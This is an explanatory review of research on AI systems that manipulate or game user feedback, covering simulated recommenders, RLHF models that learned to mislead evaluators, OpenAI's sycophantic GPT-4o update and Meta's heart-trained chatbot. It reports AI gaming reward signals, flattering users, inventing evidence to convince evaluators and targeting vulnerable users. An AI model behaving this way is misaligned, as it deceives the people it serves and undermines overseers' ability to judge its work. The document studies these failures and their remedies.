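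Users adapt their preferences to what they expect to see. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences, and added a tendency to overestimate how often common topics will appear. If a slate contains 50% sport, 30% politics and 20% science, the user expects the next slate to contain about 78% sport, 17% politics and 5% science. A slate dominated by one topic thus shifts users' preferences strongly towards that topic.

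The researchers generated 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each, using 7,500 to train the network and the rest to check it. In half of them, the recommender kept choosing among slates that each concentrated on one kind of content. In the other half, it showed an even mix 80% of the time. The network's predictions were nearly as good as those of an exact calculation using the actual rule for how users change. But the data contained far more near-random recommendations than a commercial site would normally have, which probably made the random-recommender baseline easier to estimate.

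### What the penalty changed

Carroll and colleagues first trained recommenders directly on the simulated users, with scores calculated from the true rule. The long-horizon versions used reinforcement learning to maximise the total over the session, while the short-sighted versions optimised only for the next step. Each figure in the table is an average over 1,000 trajectories, and the last column is engagement minus the initial score.

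| Recommender | Engagement | Initial score | Random-recommender score | Sum of the three | "Distance" from initial preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 | 7.57 |
| Long-horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 | −0.93 |
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 | 3.72 |
| Short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 | 2.59 |

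Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender moved users into a cluster near 270°, which is 140° from their average starting point. An item that perfectly suits a user at 270° would have scored −0.77 with that user at the average starting point. The short-sighted recommender had a similar but much weaker effect. Under random recommendations, users drifted towards the other attractor and remained more spread out.

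With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept users closer to both baselines and offered items that suited their original tastes. Engagement fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Most companies would probably consider that a large drop, though Carroll and colleagues call it slight. Engagement was only about 8% lower than with the ordinary short-sighted recommender.

Oddly, the penalty raised the short-sighted recommender's engagement from 5.71 to 6.20. This can happen because a recommender that maximises each step separately does not necessarily maximise the total, with or without a penalty. Carroll and colleagues describe its behaviour as somewhat arbitrary.

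Two features of the simulation make the task easier for the penalised recommender. All users start near 130°, so showing everyone similar content would earn a good initial score, and the experiment therefore doesn't show that the method can protect the tastes of very different people. Users also have to pick something from every slate and cannot leave. On a real site, a recommender that kept catering to users' old tastes might lose those users. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding an option to choose nothing.

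### A "distance" that can be negative

The measure in the last column of the table compares how well the chosen items suit users' original and current preferences, so unlike a true distance, it can be negative. For the penalised long-horizon recommender, it is −0.93, meaning the items suited users' original preferences better than their current ones. At least some users' preferences must therefore have changed.

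For example, if a user's preferences move from 130° to 100° and the user chooses an item at 130°, the item scores 0.87 by current preferences and 1 by initial ones. The "distance" is therefore −0.13, even though the preferences have moved by 30°. The "distance" can also be zero after a much larger change. If the preferences move from 130° to 270° and the user chooses an item at 200°, halfway between, both scores are 0.34.

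This affects training as well as measurement. Subtracting a negative number adds to the reward, so the recommender can increase its reward by serving tastes that people no longer have. Derek's assistant has the same fault when it keeps encouraging him to write poetry. Carroll and colleagues note that other measures could replace theirs. The cosine distance between initial and current interests, which Farquhar and colleagues used, is never negative and would detect the change in both examples.

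In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose limiting a true distance instead of trading it off against engagement. At each step, they compare the average preferences expected under the recommender with those expected under a baseline policy. The difference must stay below one limit at every step, and the total over all steps must stay below another. They leave the baseline open because a suitable one might be minimal intervention in one setting and a human tutor in another. They report no experiment.

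Under a limit of this kind, large gains in engagement can't offset large changes in a person, but the system can still benefit from influence up to the limit. Because the limit uses averages, it can also miss some influence. A recommender that was equally likely to push someone to the political left or right might leave their expected position unchanged and so stay within the limit.

### Training inside the learned simulator

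A company would not want to test a manipulative recommender on real users, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the long-horizon training with the learned network in place of the simulated users. They then evaluated each recommender twice, once with the true rule and once with the network's estimates. The table gives the sum of the three scores.

| Trained on | Penalty | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|---|
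| True simulated users | No | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| True simulated users | Yes | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Learned simulator | No | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Learned simulator | Yes | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The learned simulator was good enough for training. The penalised recommender trained in it scored 15.52 with the true users, almost as high as the one trained with them directly. The simulator was much less reliable for evaluation, since the unpenalised recommender scored 7.17 in it but only 3.36 with the true users.

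Most of that error came from the random-recommender baseline, where the network estimated a score of 1.48 instead of the true −1.83. Its estimate of engagement was almost right, at 6.49 instead of 6.40. The network could predict how much these users would engage but not what they would have wanted without the recommender's influence. This is a serious weakness because a company can check predicted engagement against real clicks, but it has no such check for predictions of uninfluenced preferences.

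The network's estimates also understated how manipulative both unpenalised recommenders were. For the one trained on true users, the gap between engagement and the random-recommender score was 8.58, but the network estimated 3.53. For the one trained in the simulator, the gap was 8.23, but the network estimated 5.01. This is probably because the network was trained on data from recommenders that chose slates largely at random, so the data included few users whom a recommender had pushed steadily in one direction.

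Despite these errors, the network rated the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one in both kinds of training, a result Carroll and colleagues emphasise. But this was an easy test, because the true sums differed by about 10 and 12 points. The network ranked the two penalised recommenders in the wrong order. It estimated 15.15 for the one trained in the simulator and 14.87 for the one trained on true users, while the true sums were 15.52 and 16.05. This is a familiar risk when the same model is used for both training and evaluation, because training can exploit the model's errors. The estimates therefore seem useful for flagging a badly manipulative recommender but not for choosing between two fairly good ones.

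### Judging success by the training score

The penalised recommender's sum of 16.05 shows that training raised the sum. It does not show that users were better off, because the sum was both the training objective and the measure of success. A recommender trained with different weights would probably score lower on this measure and higher on one that used its own weights.

Carroll and colleagues consider the sum a better guide than any one of the three scores, because none of them fully captures what is good for a user. This is a reasonable way to choose an objective, but evaluating the result requires separate evidence. They report in their introduction that the long-horizon recommender did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than the penalised one. These percentages come from the sum, whose weights and zero point are arbitrary, so they don't measure harm.

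Part of the evidence is not circular, because the researchers did not train the unpenalised recommenders on either baseline. Their poor baseline scores therefore reflect what maximising engagement did to these users. The comparison with the short-sighted recommender also shows that planning further ahead strengthened the effect. But Carroll and colleagues designed the environment so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they say that this will not be true of every real setting.

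The simulation has no measure of true utility. In Liang and colleagues' shop, a television either had the required feature or lacked it, but nothing on the circle makes a preference at 270° worse for the user than one at 130°. The change seems troubling if the circle represents political opinion, and perhaps harmless if it represents musical taste. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues against treating every significant change in preference as manipulation. It suggests asking users directly, for example about how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month. Their answers could provide a separate measure of success if researchers collected them before the recommender could change them.

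In the 2024 paper that introduced Bob and Derek, Carroll and colleagues set a stricter standard for cases where a person's possible preferences disagree. They call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if it does at least as well as inaction according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. This standard prevents Bob's later enthusiasm from outweighing his original dislike, but it also leaves doing nothing as the only acceptable policy in his case. The weighted sum permits useful recommendations because it permits some losses, and the designers have to decide how large those losses may be.

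### Later work with simulated users

Later recommender research has mostly developed other parts of this approach. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) also learns a model of users from their histories and trains a recommender on its predictions. There, "counterfactual" refers to how a user would respond to a candidate recommendation, not to the preferences they would have had without the recommender. The model adds each predicted response to the history it uses to predict the next one, so a system trained on these rewards over many steps could still earn more reward by changing the user's preferences.

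*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* penalises harm instead of preference shift. Its recommender never suggests harmful items, but users can find them elsewhere, and recommendations can affect how much they want to do so. Penalising harm removes the need for a preference baseline, as long as the designers can say which items are harmful. Carroll and colleagues intend their method for cases where designers cannot specify this.

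Other researchers have replaced hand-written users with language models. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 such users saw recommendations only for action and horror films, and rated 500 randomly selected films after 5, 20 and 50 pages. Their ratings of action and horror tended to rise, particularly after 20 pages, while ratings of very different genres generally fell. So language-model users can show a preference shift without an explicit formula for it. The cause is less certain than in a hand-written simulation, because a long history of horror films may simply lead the model to play a horror fan.

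In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger simulation, with 5,000 users choosing office products and 20,000 choosing toys and games. They retrained the recommenders on the users' choices after each of 15 rounds. Recommendations narrowed less with recommenders that generate a code for each item than with conventional ones. The study did not test a penalty on preference shift.

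But its design would suit such a test. Each user has a fixed profile, which a language model wrote from real purchase records, and a second profile, which the model updates as the user makes new choices. Researchers could score every choice by both profiles, and run a copy of each user with random recommendations to get the other baseline.

Researchers would first need to check that the profiles measure only preferences. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that making users simulated by language models more active led them to interact with items that did not match their tastes, apparently to keep browsing. Their satisfaction scores also rose with the number of pages they viewed, despite the mismatch. Giving each user a personal standard for judging a page reduced the problem. Without such a correction, a recommender that only made users browse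 for longer could appear to have changed what they like.

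## Do the findings carry over to real users and deployed systems?

The problem carries over to real people, though mostly in milder forms than in the simulations. Training on approval has made models more convincing when they are wrong, more flattering, or too quick to say goodbye. There is much less evidence about the remedies. Liang and colleagues had 200 people try their shopping chatbots, but hardly anyone else has tested an influence-blind system against an otherwise identical one with real users. No company appears to have published such a comparison.

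### Human evaluators and persuasive models

The best-known experiment with people, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tested whether standard training makes a model better at a task or only better at convincing people. Its models had only 7 billion parameters, so it is better evidence that the second effect exists than of how large that effect would be today. The paper tests for the problem rather than a remedy, although one side experiment comes close to testing a remedy.

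In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a short Python program, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run their own tests. For each task, the evaluators judged the model's outputs from before and after training on 250 questions, without knowing which version had produced each one. They earned more for correct judgements.

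The evaluators' judgements didn't feed back into the training. For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models in separate runs, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. For programming, the reward depended on whether the program passed the problem's two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

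| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' answers were correct barely more often after training. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless.

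The three-minute time limit matters, though. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, and someone reading 250 words a minute would get through about 750 in that time. The evaluators therefore had to rely heavily on the model's argument, and training had made the model better at inventing evidence and staying consistent. They would presumably have made fewer mistakes with an hour, but Wen and colleagues point out that much of the feedback companies use comes from anonymous people who spend about a minute on each judgement.

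Insulating an evaluator from influence doesn't help if the evaluator checks too little. In the programming task, the reward came from tests rather than anyone's opinion, so the model had nobody to persuade during training. Training still produced programs that fooled people, because people checked them in much the same way as those tests did. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

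The side experiment rewarded the models for getting the answer right or for passing all the tests, which is a form of insulated evaluation. On 160 of the questions, the models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often than those of the models trained on the weaker rewards. As in Liang and colleagues' shop experiment, however, the evaluation was both insulated and better informed, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In the reading task, the reward depended only on the choice of answer, so the model's explanations were often unconvincing and left people unsure.

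Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. A similar method had been nearly perfect at catching a model that its developers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On Wen and colleagues' model, the method did little better than guessing. Success at finding planted deception may therefore be weak evidence that a method can find deception that a model picks up from ordinary feedback.

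### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the rollout. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The episode is the most prominent case of the problem in a deployed product, but it was not an experiment.

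OpenAI states that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. In the company's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

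Several of OpenAI's checks missed the model's sycophancy. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in a live A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

OpenAI only partly explains why the A/B test was a poor safeguard. The measures it uses in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If a model has learned in training to win those ratings by flattery, it will likely get good ratings in the test too. The ratings from Liang and colleagues' simulated customers had the same weakness.

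OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions, then spent about a day restoring the previous version. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the numbers look good, and to have volunteers try models before launch. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted earlier that week, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

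None of these changes amounts to influence-blind training. Training for long-term satisfaction should discourage flattery that users come to regret, but it would also reward a chatbot for making people dependent on it if they stayed happy with that. Similarly, it would reward converting Bob to conspiracy theories, since he was very satisfied in the long run.

Outside accounts are more definite about the cause. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, says OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to overtraining on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI itself names several changes and reports no version trained without the thumbs signal. The article also says that testers were told to focus on tone and style, whereas OpenAI says only that some of them were more concerned about those things. The ratings were plausibly the main cause,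 but the published evidence doesn't establish this.

### Meta's live test of user reactions

Meta's experiment is closer to a controlled test of the problem, because the researchers varied the weight of user feedback and kept the other weights fixed. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, which reported the chatbot that said "bye" too often, describes training on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that Meta AI users can add to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later.

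The researchers trained a reward model on a million past replies to predict which ones would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and randomly assigned users to them, with at least a million prompts for each.

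| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is only about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The smaller increase is uncertain because its 95% interval runs from under 1% to about 19%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many.

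The goodbyes are the clearest sign of gaming. Past replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where user dependence is also a concern. The researchers did not report whether anyone was better or worse off, or whether the chatbot treated vulnerable people differently. The experiment therefore provides little evidence for or against the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found in simulation.

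Meta's reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. These flaws could matter more than the farewells. Filtering such cases out of its training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward.

The method partly removes the incentive to influence users, though it wasn't designed to. The reward is a fixed prediction for a single reply, so during training the chatbot gains nothing from changing a user who will rate it later. Everitt and colleagues proposed predicted clicks for a similar reason. But the hearts came from people who had just read the reply, so the reward model still learned from any flattery that pleased them. Retraining the reward model on reactions to the new chatbot would also bring back the incentive to influence users, as it would with predicted clicks.

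### Do people want what the feed gives them?

Ranking content by engagement often doesn't give people what they say they want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed. Twitter's algorithm amplified emotional content that was hostile to other groups and that users said made them feel worse. Users did not prefer the political tweets it picked.

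The researchers also worked out a ranking by stated preferences, which contained less hostile content but might have reinforced echo chambers. In a summary of the study, Pandey and Milli warn that the ranking drew on only twenty tweets per user, ten of which the engagement algorithm had already picked. People might have welcomed civil posts from the other side if the pool had contained any. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) partly supports this more hopeful reading. Young adults built news feeds that differed from an engagement-maximising feed even more than random ones did, yet showed them a similar amount from the other side of politics.

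These studies test the problem, or at least its premise that clicks are a poor guide to what people want. There is also evidence that the link from recommendations to beliefs in Everitt and colleagues' diagram exists in real people. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) describes an experiment by Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen in which simple changes to how posts were sampled and ranked substantially influenced the beliefs people formed.

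Trials of the alternative are smaller or less direct. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people were interviewed about what they wanted to see in their feed. They preferred the resulting feed to the baseline 48% of the time, preferred the baseline 29% of the time, and had no preference 23% of the time. When people set up their feed through a structured manual process, they showed no reliable preference for it over the baseline. This is a modest success for reflective preferences, and it suggests that how people are asked matters. The study measured which feed people preferred, but not how the feeds affected them.

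*Frictions in News Consumption* (Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, 2025) reports a large field experiment on Facebook in which a simple interface prompted people to actively choose which news outlets to follow. Their choices became less partisan and closer to their stated preferences, and the reduction in slant persisted. The interface changed which outlets people followed but left Facebook's ranking of posts unchanged.

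At least one company uses stated preferences in a live product. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes surveys that ask randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests. The company's earlier rules for guessing interests had a precision of 48.3%, so slightly more than half of the interests they identified were wrong. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) reports improvements in matching and retention, but retention is itself a measure of engagement.

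### Longer trials, and how insulated they are

The largest and longest trial, reported in Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, followed 9,386 people who used Facebook, X and Reddit through a browser extension for six months around the 2024 American election. The extension gave each person the usual feeds or one of five alternatives, none of which ranked by stated preferences. According to Stafford's *Another algorithm is possible*, the alternatives added reliable news, promoted posts with approval from both parties, challenged political stereotypes or pushed down toxic posts. On average, they reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 degrees on a scale of 100.

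Other trials tested the content of the feed. EurekAlert! describes a ten-day experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, in which 1,256 people on X saw feeds reordered by how much partisan hostility and anti-democratic content the posts contained. Northwestern University (2026) reports a two-month comparison of an engagement feed, a chronological one and one that reduced the influence of extreme users. The third feed cut exposure to toxic posts without making the platform less enjoyable.

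None of these trials tests influence-blind training. The experimenters mostly chose a ranking rule in advance and measured its effects, so no system could learn to increase its reward by changing people.

Recommendation algorithms can also influence rankings based on stated preferences. Surveys avoid the pull of provocative headlines, but respondents' tastes may already reflect years of recommendations. Meta asks its question inside the video feed, so the questionnaire problem described earlier applies there too. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reorders posts by a user's own values but takes them from the user's existing "For You" timeline, so the engagement algorithm has already decided which posts are available.

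Recording people's preferences before a trial and scoring the feed by those answers would give better insulation, but it would again risk locking people into their old tastes. Epstein, one of the researchers who built an extension that reorders feeds by users' stated values, raises a similar worry that it could produce feeds that do little more than echo personal tastes (Stanford University, 2026).

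The small effect in the six-month trial weakly supports Farquhar and colleagues' guess that political beliefs are fairly stable, because even rankings designed to change people's feelings towards the other party barely did so. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, and nobody adjusted the feeds by trial and error to find what would influence each person, as a learner with an incentive to influence people might.

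### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

Most of the experiments on remedies depend on simulated users, and recent measurements show that language models play users poorly. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the same customers, dealing with the same AI agent, in 165 airline and retail tasks. An index from 0 to 100 measured how closely the models matched people in how they wrote, shared information, asked questions and reacted to errors, how often the agent succeeded, and how they rated the agent. Different groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. The best simulator scored 76.0, and GPT-4o-mini, which played the users in Williams and colleagues' action advice environment, scored 72.1.

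The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. It was also polite in 49% of messages, compared with 15% for people. People were more likely to complain that something was ridiculous, while simulators tended to try another approach. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

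Other studies have also found gaps between simulated and real users. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated users of a search assistant wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap for 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks. Better instructions don't seem to be enough to close these gaps. With rewritten prompts in *AutoSim*, a classifier could still tell simulated sessions from real ones fairly reliably. When Zhou and colleagues told a simulator about the differences they had found, its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

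The most important difference between simulated and real users, for manipulation, may be that simulated users write more. A user who explains everything in the first message gives a chatbot more clues about what would please them, so it should be harder to target real people from one short message. A deployed chatbot may make up for this by drawing on a long history of conversations.

GPT-5.1 rated the agent's overall performance higher than people did, by 18% of the scale. But Williams and colleagues' training used only the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, so raising every rating equally would not change which conversations it used. The choice of conversations could change if simulated users overrate manipulative replies more than honest ones, which Zhou and colleagues did not measure.

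They also warn that their results may not extend to clinical or open-ended social conversations, the kinds closest to therapy talk. Their participants were playing a role, so even the human figures may differ from those for customers whose flights had really been cancelled. They suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check whether the systems still rank in the same order. Nobody has done this for a path-specific objective or MONA.

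### The difficulty of testing on vulnerable people

Cost is part of the explanation. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2024) put the cost of recruiting and paying participants for one ranking algorithm at about $50,000. Collecting judgements can be cheaper. Wen and colleagues paid up to $3 for a three-minute reading judgement. At $3 each, the 10,000 comparisons used to train each of Liang and colleagues' chatbots would cost $30,000.

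An experiment with real users is much more expensive if gameable users are rare. If 2% of people are gameable, an experimenter who wants 100 of them in each of two groups has to screen about 10,000 people. The training method Williams and colleagues used also needs new conversations with every version of the model, so the experimenter can't collect the data once and reuse it.

The ethical difficulty is harder to solve with more funding. A direct test would mean letting a chatbot learn, from interactions with real gamblers, to encourage their gambling because doing so earns good ratings. Warning the participants would change the reactions being studied, and people who depend heavily on a chatbot may be the least able to judge the risk. Stopping at the first sign of harm would often end the experiment before it produced anything to compare.

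Companies are in a different position because they already train on feedback from real users. Meta's internal review board judged its experiment with hearts to pose minimal risk, and the researchers analysed conversations without identifying details under the platform's terms of service. A company already doing this kind of training could assign some users to a better-insulated version without exposing anyone to more manipulation than before, but it would still have to check that the new version gave good advice.

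Outside researchers can use harmless substitutes, such as questions about a reading passage or an imaginary television, where a wrong answer hurts nobody and the truth is easy to check. Changes in preference are harder to study this way, but researchers could, for example, train an ordinary recommender and an influence-blind one on people's choices among styles of puzzle, then see whether the ordinary one learned to make everybody like the style that is easiest to predict.

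## Why can influence persist after the incentive for it is removed?

Removing the incentive to influence people changes what training rewards, but the system's outputs can still affect them. A system with nothing to gain from changing its users can still exploit a weakness they already have, change them as a side effect, or influence them in a way its designers overlooked. The designers also have to decide whose judgement counts when a person changes, and every rule researchers have compared risks either unwanted influence or too much caution.

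### Exploiting a flaw the user already has

Influence-blind training can only remove reward that depends on a change in the user. The frozen-user test is a thought experiment for identifying that reward. In it, a user with the same wishes, beliefs and experiences as before the chatbot's reply rates both the harmful reply and a good one. If this frozen user still rates the harmful reply higher, its advantage didn't come from changing the user, and influence-blind training won't remove that advantage.

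The table applies the test to Williams and colleagues' four environments. The answers are inferences from how the simulation produces its ratings, not experimental findings.

| Environment | Where the harmful reply gets its advantage | Does it still win with a frozen user? |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user's existing wish for approval | Yes |
| Political questions | The user's existing political views | Yes |
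| Action advice | The user's enjoyment of an act the chatbot encouraged | Not in the later rating |
| Booking assistance | What the reply makes the user believe about the booking, or want from the trip | Mostly not |

In therapy talk, the gambler wants approval before the chatbot replies, and the notes that identify gameable users also exist before the reply. Influence-blind training would therefore not be expected to prevent the targeting of a 2% minority, which is probably the most worrying result of that experiment. A remedy would have to replace or correct the user's judgement. Real patients may differ somewhat from the simulated ones, because a reply can change their minds as they read it, and insulation would remove the part of the reward that comes from this change.

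In action advice, the frozen user hasn't gambled, so their later rating no longer rises, though they may still like the first reply. In booking assistance, a lie makes the user believe the booking succeeded, while an honest reply makes them realise it failed. If neither reply can change what the user believes, the lie loses most of its advantage, but the chatbot is also no longer rewarded for informing the user, as in Sahbane and colleagues' second signalling game.

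Williams and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they explain why they call the behaviour *feedback gaming* rather than *feedback tampering*, an older term. To them, tampering suggests a deeper and more lasting change, such as a change in someone's values. They find it more natural to say that their models exploited a flaw in the user's reward than that the models modified the reward, although both descriptions fit the mathematics. The frozen-user test suggests that the first description fits the therapy talk and political questions environments better than the other two.

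### Side effects that go together with reward

Everitt and colleagues point out that a control incentive, by definition, does not cover side effects. On the simulated news site, for instance, users' preferences drifted even when recommendations were random. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) describes a more troubling case, where the influence that designers tried to stop rewarding always occurs together with something they still reward.

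Armstrong and Gorman give the example of a mobile game that chooses an opponent for each new player, and they cite a patent for this kind of matching. A beginner who loses to a stronger player with an expensive weapon may blame the defeat on the weapon and buy one. To remove the incentive to distort how players rank the weapons, the designers could score each match by the purchases a player would make with the player's original ranking, much as Everitt and colleagues proposed to use predicted clicks.

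Restoring the original ranking removes the incentive in the simplest case, where the expensive weapon is a flashy sword no better than a plain longsword. Both opponents teach the beginner that swords are useful, but only the one with the flashy sword distorts the ranking. With the original ranking restored, the system predicts that the beginner will buy the cheaper sword whichever opponent it chooses. It gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword, but it also has no reason to avoid that opponent.

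In a variant of this example, an expensive mace replaces the flashy sword. The mace is also no better than the longsword, but watching it in use teaches the beginner how to fight with one, so the beginner's knowledge and ranking of the weapons change together.

| Opponent's weapon | Weapon the beginner learns to use | Beginner's ranking | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Longsword | Original | Longsword |
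| Mace | Mace | Favours the mace | Mace |
| Mace | Mace | Original, put back by the designers | Never observed |

The score for choosing the opponent with the mace depends on the last row, which never occurs, so the system has to estimate it from the other two rows. Two explanations fit those rows equally well. If the ranking determines the purchase, the beginner in the last row buys the longsword and the method works. If knowledge determines the purchase, the beginner buys the mace, and the system keeps promoting maces as if the designers had changed nothing.

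With more data, the system might find players who learned to use the mace without changing their ranking, but those players could be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores a weapon's power and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then choose everyone's opponents based on what the artist did.

In a comment on the post, researchers who had helped define control incentives agreed that a system can still influence a variable that it has no incentive to control. They had added "instrumental" to the term to stress the difference between control as a means and control as a side effect. Another commenter countered that the problem is more dangerous than this suggests, because the system can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

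Side effects can also accompany reward when the system's predictions are perfect. Farquhar and colleagues suggest a case where the content a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalise them. The recommender would choose that content even if it had no effect on the user's views, so the recommender has no control incentive on those views. It still radicalises the user reliably, so views that could withstand random influence may not withstand this. Farquhar and colleagues call such effects incentivised side effects and consider them an important subject for future work.

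Whether this counts as an incentive depends on the definition. Carroll and colleagues say an objective creates an incentive to influence people if every optimal policy makes them develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. This definition covers the radicalising recommender. They chose this broader definition partly because Farquhar and colleagues' simulation showed that preferences may not be stable. Both groups accept that such influence can occur, so much of their disagreement is about what to call it.

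### Routes the designers did not list

A path-specific objective blocks only the routes that pass through the states its designers listed. The designers need a causal graph to make this list, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that in real settings it is unclear how to divide the world into the graph's nodes. In the game, the designers listed the player's ranking of weapons but not the player's knowledge.

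Training exploited a gap like this in Williams and colleagues' booking assistant. When a filter removed the false claims from its training data, the chatbot learned to talk users out of their trips. An influence-blind version that froze only the user's belief about the booking might do the same, because the chatbot could still improve its rating by making the user less keen to travel. Hindsight simulation leaves a different gap, because Liang and colleagues' customers still read a possibly persuasive conversation before they choose a shop.

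The obvious remedy is to list more states. According to another comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post, the designers could treat the player's knowledge the same way as the ranking, then do the same for the next thing that affects purchases, and so on. But each addition makes the system less able to increase purchases by any means, and eventually it would be simpler to choose opponents with a random number generator.

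Some changes in a person should also affect the score. Carroll and colleagues note that methods for learning people's preferences also pick up beliefs, emotions and temporary appetites. For example, someone who has just eaten breakfast no longer wants another. If the designers froze appetite along with everything else, the assistant would score a second breakfast using the person's hunger from before the first.

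### Whose preferences should set the baseline?

Even designers who had listed every route would need a baseline, and choosing one involves a value judgement. To make that choice explicit, Carroll and colleagues introduce the *dynamic reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP). The standard reinforcement learning model has states of the world, actions, a rule for what happens next and one reward function. A DR-MDP adds the person's cognitive state, θ, meaning whatever affects their evaluations. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world.

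The same action can therefore have several scores, and the designers have to choose between them. Write s for the state of the world, a for the action, and R(s, a | θ) for the score that the person would give in cognitive state θ. Three of the possible objectives are

real-time objective = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ | θₜ)

initial objective = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ | θ₀)

natural objective = Σₜ E[ R(sₜ, aₜ | θ) ], with θ drawn from how the person would be at time t if the system did nothing

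Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every cognitive state θ the person could reach. Treating θ as another part of the world doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the designers still have to choose which θ to use to score each step.

One of their examples shows why they can't use a formula to make this decision. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which will leave her energised, or do nothing. She rates a nudge at minus 100 when she is tired and plus 100 when she is energised. When energised, she also wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and would object.

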